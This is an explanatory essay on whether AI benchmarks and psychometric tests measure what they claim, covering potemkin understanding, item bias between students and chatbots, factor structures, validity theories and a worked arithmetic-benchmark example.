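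The framework is stricter still, because one wrong answer anywhere means that r isn't r₀. That is too strict, since a poet who once miscounts a syllable can still understand haikus. Error rates are a more sensible measure, but the framework doesn't specify how low they must be for a model to count as understanding.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model may have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it may have no consistent idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

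The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random answers. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but two reasoning models did so far less often, DeepSeek-R1 2% of the time and o3-mini slightly less. This kind of incoherence was therefore already rare in some models by early 2025. But consistency doesn't guarantee success, as DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks.

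A contradiction can even be a sign that a model has the concept. When asked about its failed ABAB poem, GPT-4o recognised that the words didn't rhyme. A person with no idea what a rhyme is couldn't do that, so the model seems to have had the concept of rhyme but failed to apply it in the poem.

The researchers also devised an automatic procedure that works for any subject. They took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and whenever a model answered one correctly, they had it do the following:

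1. Write five related questions.
2. Answer each of them.
3. Write a version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. Grade the answers in a separate query.

Each model should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. The models' grades were wrong by this standard 31% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mancoridis and colleagues double the average to 0.62 and call it a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, and that the procedure misses any wrong answers the model accepts.

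But a mistake doesn't always show a misunderstanding. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then made up a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it. People who know what a cousin is can also lose count at third cousins. Similarly, a model that overlooks a subtle error may understand the concept but be poor at checking answers. The keystone here was also a single multiple-choice question, and a correct answer to it wouldn't prove that a student understood the topic either.

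The models in this study are now far behind the best, but newer models in the PotARCin experiment described above also solved many puzzles without being able to use the same rule reliably in other tasks.

### The same score in two groups

Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys the expression is a sign of terror, and the robot is running a program. Counting smiles would therefore be a reasonable test of happiness in babies but a very poor one in monkeys.

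Psychologists call the missing property *measurement invariance*. A test has it when two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics question in difficult English breaks this rule for pupils still learning the language. For a test to meet it across people and machines, *h* and *f* in the earlier formula for a test score would have to be the same for both.

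In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students and chatbots with the same overall ability. Comparing the groups' averages wouldn't show whether a test measures the same thing in both, because one group may be better at the subject. The study used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students and the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times.

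For each question, the researchers fitted an equation:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b·R + d·G + e·R·G

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. R is the number of *other* questions the test-taker got right, used as a measure of ability, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If d and e are both zero, the question works the same way for both groups. If only d differs from zero, the question favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If e also differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

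To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times. No entrance exam question raised a false alarm. A few chemistry questions did, and the worst of these barely distinguished strong students from weak ones.

With the real chatbots, the method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, one of them unreliable, and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. The differences went both ways. Here are four of the flagged chemistry questions, with the plain share of right answers:

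| What the question required | Students | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 87% |
| Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Interpreting a simplified picture of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Realising that "the same conditions" lets gas volumes stand for amounts | 78% | 37% |

So a chatbot and a student with the same total score may well have answered different questions correctly. The salt question tests for a common mistake, which a student who doesn't understand salt will probably make. A machine that doesn't understand salt may not tend to make that mistake, so it could be more likely to pass by luck. Its right answer would then be weaker evidence of understanding than the student's.

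The picture question is more likely to have underestimated the chatbots' knowledge of chemistry, because they had trouble with diagrams in general. Two chemistry experts suggested these explanations, but they already knew which group each question favoured and didn't examine the unflagged questions for comparison. Zeinfeld and colleagues also pooled older and newer chatbots, whose scores formed two clusters, and warn that the newer ones' training data may have included the questions.

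Still, some of the same questions are hard for both models and people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that models' answers can rank questions from easy to hard in much the same order as people's answers do, though the match varies widely between subjects. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, the answers of ten models made the questions look easier than they were for people.

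### Do the answers go together in the same way?

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so researchers check which answers go together. People who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they talk to strangers, and psychologists explain this by a trait, extraversion. Researchers use *factor analysis* to infer a small number of underlying traits, or factors, from such correlations. The result is the questionnaire's *latent structure*. If models' answers have a different structure, their "extraversion" score probably doesn't measure extraversion.

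People's answers to a widely used set of personality questionnaires yield five factors, known as the Big Five. *Personality Without Persons?* found that four of the five collapsed into one in models' answers, with correlations of at least 0.92. Models also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they often accept both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared three models with people on two questionnaires and concluded that the traits these questionnaires measure in people may not exist in models.

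Similar structures can also be misleading. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could stand in for people in surveys about work. It measured how closely the models' factors resembled people's, using a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match. Each question has a *loading* on a factor, a number for how strongly its answers depend on that factor. If a question's loading is *a* for people and *b* for a model, the usual formula is

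φ = Σ(a·b) / √(Σa² · Σb²)

where the sums run over all the questions. This number is easily high by accident. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a model, φ is 0.97, even though the most and least important questions have changed places.

On a 17-question survey of engagement at work, the models' match with people averaged 0.86, but chance alone gave an average of 0.76. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance could explain, including one that scored 0.856. On questions about work performance, however, the match was closer than chance could explain. Across all four questionnaires, a single general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the pattern in models' answers than in people's. The models gave related answers to questions that people treat as separate.

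Comparing factor structures at all is difficult because factors come from differences between test-takers, and *Personality Without Persons?* found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. A questionnaire given to a group of near-identical people might not yield five factors either, but that would not show that those people had no personalities.

The test's format matters too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how Ye and colleagues looked for values in models' free writing, rather than in their choices from fixed answers, and largely found the structure that psychologists expect in people. Lee and colleagues kept the usual abstract statements about personality but added choices in detailed scenarios, and also found sensible relations between traits. So some of the failures may be due to the questionnaires, just as Hudson's "more" question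 may have hidden what children could do.

Models can predict how traits correlate in people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models were given real people's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations but exaggerated them. However, a model could make such predictions without having the traits itself.

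### Do unusual mistakes rule out understanding?

A mistake doesn't count against understanding if its cause lies outside what the test is meant to measure, however strange the mistake looks. A colour-blind botanist will misidentify some flowers in ways that none of her colleagues would, but that doesn't mean she fails to understand botany. The chatbots' trouble with diagrams may be similar. Their trouble with rhymes and syllables may be too, since a language model works with tokens rather than spoken sounds.

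People also fail to use what they can explain or recite, so they don't meet the ideal of an interpretation that never conflicts with itself. Some of the children in Le Corre's study counted five apples correctly and then gave a different number when asked how many there were. Few adults solve Wason's puzzle about vowels and even numbers, although solving it depends on understanding the word "if", which they use every day.

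The same problem affects comparisons between what models say about themselves and what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that earlier studies found a gap between the two using broad personality traits, which only weakly predict particular actions even in people. When they asked 11 leading models about their intentions towards a specific action, the answers matched the models' behaviour about as well as people's do, provided the answers and behaviour came from the same conversation. When they came from separate conversations, the match held only for some kinds of behaviour.

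*Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects more broadly that linguists who call models' competence an illusion are judging them by disputed theories of what language is. The potemkin framework is less open to this objection because it tests only whether a system uses a concept correctly. But calling a model's failure inhuman assumes that people don't fail in the same way, which the framework's makers didn't measure.

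An employer who hires someone with a chemistry qualification expects her to be able to read a diagram of a solution, because people who can do the rest of the chemistry can usually do that too. A chatbot's exam score doesn't support the same expectation, even if the chatbot fails to read the diagram only because it processes images poorly. *Position* (2025) argues on similar grounds that researchers should establish what a human test measures in models before they interpret the scores, or develop separate tests for AI.

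A researcher could test whether potemkins are peculiar to machines by giving the haiku, game-theory and bias tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. If these people made few mistakes, or if each person's mistakes all followed from one wrong rule, the assumption behind short exams would hold for people but not for the models. If they also got 40% of the writing tasks wrong, with no obvious pattern, a correct definition would be a poor test of understanding in people too.

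## How to support the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning

The people who build a benchmark are best placed to show what it measures, but many don't try. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Their count included papers that merely suggested the questions resemble what users ask.

### What the 445 papers reported

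The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded which ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what the tasks were, how the scoring worked and what the authors concluded.

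Two experts independently read 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, they would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are less exact than they look.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this leaves many claims without the analysis they need, though the other comparisons aren't all noise. All the data in 12% of the benchmarks, and some of the data in another 27%, was chosen because it was easy to get.

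Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, including what it leaves out.
- Measure only that ability, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- When reusing old questions, explain their weaknesses and compare the new results with the old ones.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
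- Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in the scores.
- Study the errors.
- Explain why the tasks and scoring support the claim.

Some benchmarks use questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward ones.

A benchmark could meet the first seven recommendations and still measure the wrong thing. The last is to provide a justification, but the checklist doesn't specify what would make one sufficient, which psychologists have argued about for seventy years.

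### Three theories of validity

Freiesleben compares three answers and prefers the oldest, from Cronbach and Meehl. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things a tester can observe. Their imaginary anxiety test had a small network that linked anxiety to sweaty palms but not to career plans.

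For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Above them are broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and at the top is a general factor that accounts for why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A researcher would then proceed in four steps:

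1. Draw up the network before writing any questions. It might predict that reasoning goes with working memory but has nothing to do with emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether it correlates with the other abilities as predicted.
4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

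The last step is the hardest because the same result can have different explanations. Some studies suggest that models reason well but have poor working memory. The reasoning benchmark may be bad, or models' reasoning may not depend on working memory the way people's does. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that a theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines.

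Messick and later Michael Kane thought validity belonged to the conclusions people draw from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this idea to AI. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, and gathers evidence that those conditions hold. For example, a school choosing a homework assistant needs evidence that the benchmark's results hold for its own pupils' homework, but it doesn't need a theory of reasoning.

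Kane's method is useful because it shows which parts of an argument still lack evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates how mature AI agents are, uses it to divide its argument into four parts. The ratings must reflect what is in an agent's files, another panel must reach the same ratings, a low level must reflect real weaknesses rather than missing documents, and the level must support the decisions people base on it. The paper says it has evidence for only parts of the first two, so a buyer knows not to rely on the rest yet.

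Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its liquid expand. Ice-cream sales also rise with the temperature, but we wouldn't normally call them a measure of it.

The case of Clever Hans is a good argument for this causal account. The horse answered questions about sums, clocks and chords correctly, as a network of related abilities would predict for an intelligent animal. Pfungst settled the matter by finding out what made Hans stop tapping. A defender of networks could reply that a better network would also have predicted success when the questioner didn't know the answer, a test Hans failed. But somebody had to suspect a cause before thinking of that test.

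Freiesleben objects to the causal account mainly because he doubts that it's clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning. Researchers who study the inside of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding two numbers. He objects to Kane's approach because it explains little about what reasoning is, and Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Networks are also practical for AI because it's easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, whereas psychologists can rarely put the same people through dozens of tests.

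His case is strong for "reasoning", because people don't agree on what the word means for a machine. It is weaker for narrow abilities, where a causal experiment may be possible. The network method also has a limited track record despite its fame. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. Freiesleben notes that others see the three accounts as complementary. A researcher could use the network to define the ability, Kane's method to fit the evidence to a particular use, and experiments to decide between causes that predict the same correlations.

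### Do reasoning benchmarks agree with each other?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked some of the correlations a network would predict. They left out eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

If reasoning is a distinct ability, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning benchmarks than on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but they often didn't. The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, using either one estimate of each model's ability for both benchmarks or a separate estimate for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark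 paired with a knowledge benchmark. So a reasoning benchmark was no easier to distinguish from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

The method can detect a difference between abilities when there is one. Some pairs of benchmarks combine a test of whether models refuse harmful requests with a test of whether they refuse harmless ones. For these pairs, treating the two abilities as separate improved the predictions by 0.062.

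Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, also predicted the similarity of their rankings about twice as strongly as whether they shared a named ability. One benchmark, BBQ, seemed to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. It includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?", where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests.

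None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Any two benchmarks will correlate if strong models do well at everything, as *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) warns. Height and vocabulary correlate in the same way among children aged four to twelve, because both increase with age. To find out whether they are related for any other reason, you would compare children of the same age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not similarly control for models' general ability.

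### Separating ability from size

Kearns (2025), who co-wrote the 445-paper review, tried to account for model size by combining two existing methods in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *Factor models*, which psychologists use for personality questionnaires, allow for errors peculiar to each test but ignore the size of the AI model. *Scaling laws* predict scores from size. A newer version, by Ruan and colleagues, first reduces a set of scores to a few numbers that represent abilities, but it doesn't allow for measurement error, so a confusingly worded test can distort its estimates of ability.

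Kearns's model has two parts:

ability = w · log(size) + remainder

adjusted score = L · ability + error

Here *w* is how much an ability grows with size, and *L* is how much a particular task depends on that ability. A model that is better than expected for its size has a positive remainder. The error term captures quirks of a single task, such as odd phrasing.

The scores need adjusting because they don't rise in a straight line. A weak model still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and a strong one can't score above 100%. Kearns describes this with an S-shaped curve:

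score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − b)))

In this formula, *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise. Kearns inverted the formula to convert the scores to a scale where straight lines fit.

He used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled items. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for model size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but far from all of it.

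In an ordinary factor model, one dominant ability explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In Kearns's model, three sizeable abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant ability was a stand-in for size. But when he kept the S-shaped adjustment and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the adjustment broke up the dominant ability and that including size made little difference.

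Including size did improve two measures of fit that penalise complicated models, but it made the overall fit slightly worse. Kearns also tested how well each method could predict scores on a task that it hadn't used to estimate the abilities. For each of the 19 tasks, he used the lower 80% of scores to predict the top 20%:

| Method | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
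| Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that estimate abilities clearly beat size alone, but the difference between the two could easily be luck (p = 0.64). Kearns's model did better on 12 of 19 tasks, and you would get at least 12 heads in 19 coin tosses nearly one time in five. About 70% of its lead in the table comes from a single task.

The models in the sample aren't independent, either. An earlier team using the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates, while Kearns kept every model with complete results. Since all 19 tasks were multiple choice, his method also couldn't separate ability from format. The method is useful for describing what a score consists of, but it hasn't yet shown that any of the three abilities should be given a name like "reasoning".

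### Advice from research on infants and animals

Statistics on existing scores won't reveal a cue that runs through all the tests. Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals, since they can't ask their subjects for an explanation and have had to become good at inventing alternatives. She offers six principles:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
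- Doubt your hypothesis, and design controls for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
- Vary the test items to see whether success carries over.
- Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
- Separate competence from performance.
- Analyse the failures, and take negative results seriously.

Her best illustration is a long dispute about puppets. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When offered both shapes, nearly all the infants reached for the triangle, which had helped. The researchers had run controls, such as checking whether infants simply preferred upward movement, and concluded that infants prefer those who help.

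In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber, a circle, bounced when it reached the top. They made it bounce at the top, at the bottom or in both places. Infants tended to choose the puppet from the scene with the bounce, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, they split evenly. Kiley Hamlin, who led the first study, replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study at 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

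Even careful researchers who used several controls missed a possible cue, which a rival team later spotted. Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss this kind of follow-up as "incremental". That dismissal matters for benchmarks because their makers have little reason to look for similar cues in their own tests.

Studying failures can also suggest how a model produces its answers. Mitchell describes research showing that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was uncommon text than when it was common text, even when the tasks were otherwise equivalent. A count of correct answers alone would not have shown this pattern.

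### A worked example: multi-step arithmetic

The claim that a benchmark measures multi-step arithmetic reasoning is too vague to test. A developer could better claim that models with higher scores are better at working out which calculations an unfamiliar everyday problem needs, and in what order, when later calculations depend on earlier ones. This version leaves out accurate calculation with large numbers and the ability to read difficult prose. Someone else might include them, but this version makes clear what would count against it.

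A typical question might be: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?" The answer is three. A high score on such questions has several possible explanations besides the one the developer wants:

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would rule it out |
| --- | --- |
| The model has seen the questions before | It does as well on new, private questions of equal difficulty |
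| It follows a familiar routine: multiply, subtract, divide | It can solve the story backwards: "After selling 30 rolls from 4 equal trays, she filled 3 bags of 6. How many rolls were on each tray?" |
| It picks the operation from a word such as "left" | It adds when the word suggests subtracting: "She sold 30 rolls and has 18 left. How many did she bake?" |
| It is good at calculating, not at choosing the steps | It writes the correct expression, (4 × 12 − 30) ÷ 6, and a computer does the calculation |
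| The prompt or software supplies the steps | It does as well without worked examples or planning software |
| Strong models do well at everything | Among models of similar general ability, the score predicts other multi-step arithmetic better than it predicts history quizzes |
| The model was lucky | The margin of error is small compared with the difference the developer is claiming |

New questions are the usual remedy for contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends keeping them private and varying their wording, to come as close as possible to an exam that nobody has seen. But new questions rule out only contamination. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that a model that has seen 10,000 problems of the same type may solve a new one by something like muscle memory. The backwards story is a better check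 for this, as long as backwards stories aren't also common in the training data.

Nwadike and colleagues also want testers to check the steps a model writes down. A tester could go further and change one. Suppose the model has written that the baker made 48 rolls, and the tester changes this to 54 and lets the model continue. If the model uses its written steps, its answer should change from three bags to four. If the answer is still three, it may not have come from those steps. The model may also have corrected the error, which would be a sign of competence, so the tester has to read what it writes next. This test provides the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, and it is feasible for arithmetic even if it isn't yet for reasoning in general.

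A score can also understate a model's reasoning, because small slips add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets single steps right 98% of the time, slips alone would lower its score on five-step problems to about 90%. A score of 90% is therefore no sign of trouble with planning, but a score of 60% would be.

Wrong answer keys can do more damage. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that correcting the faulty questions in GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. They flag questions that generally better models get wrong more often than worse models do. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws. A developer should use this method carefully, because if strong models rely on the word "left", it will also flag the question about the 18 remaining rolls, which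 is one of the most useful in the test.

If the models pass every check in the table, the developer can defend the longer version of the claim, but perhaps not the word "reasoning". Nwadike and colleagues reserve that word for cases where both the next step and the decision to stop depend on earlier results. The bakery problem takes three steps whatever the numbers are. A problem that fits their definition better is "A baker starts with 3 rolls and keeps doubling the number until she has more than 100. How many times does she double it?" If the benchmark has no problems like that, "multi-step arithmetic" is a safer name for what it measures.

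If models pass with new numbers but fail the backwards stories, the results support only the narrower claim that the models solve familiar kinds of multi-step problems. Bean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. Some developers now limit their claims from the start. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) says its scores reflect performance rather than competence, although its title refers to understanding.

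### When prediction is enough

Many people who use a benchmark don't care what it measures. Suppose a company finds that models with higher scores on a trivia quiz resolve more customer complaints. The company can use the quiz to choose a model, even though the quiz doesn't measure skill with complaints and both results may just improve with model size. Cronbach and Meehl recognised this kind of test, in which the investigator mainly wants to predict some outcome and checks the scores against that outcome.

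It is enough for the quiz to predict how well a model handles complaints if the company has checked those predictions against real complaints, using models similar to the ones it is choosing between, and if developers aren't training models to do well on the quiz. If they are, scores can rise without models getting better at handling complaints. A test that measures the skill itself is safer because it is harder to raise the score without improving the skill.

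Many benchmarks haven't passed even this simpler check. *Gold vs. Translation* cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exams didn't predict how well models did with real clinical records. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and eight practical tasks that should need common sense. The benchmarks consistently helped predict results on only a few of the tasks. Revised versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order and predicted no better. Repairing a benchmark may therefore make its scores easier to interpret without making them more useful for prediction.

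Testing a benchmark's predictions also requires outcomes to check them against, and for the most serious uses there may be none. The European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks as one way to determine whether it does. A regulator assessing whether a model could help someone cause a disaster can't wait for disasters to happen to see whether test scores predicted them. She has to rely on evidence that the test measures the dangerous ability, and that a model which fails it isn't failing just because of the wording or the setup.
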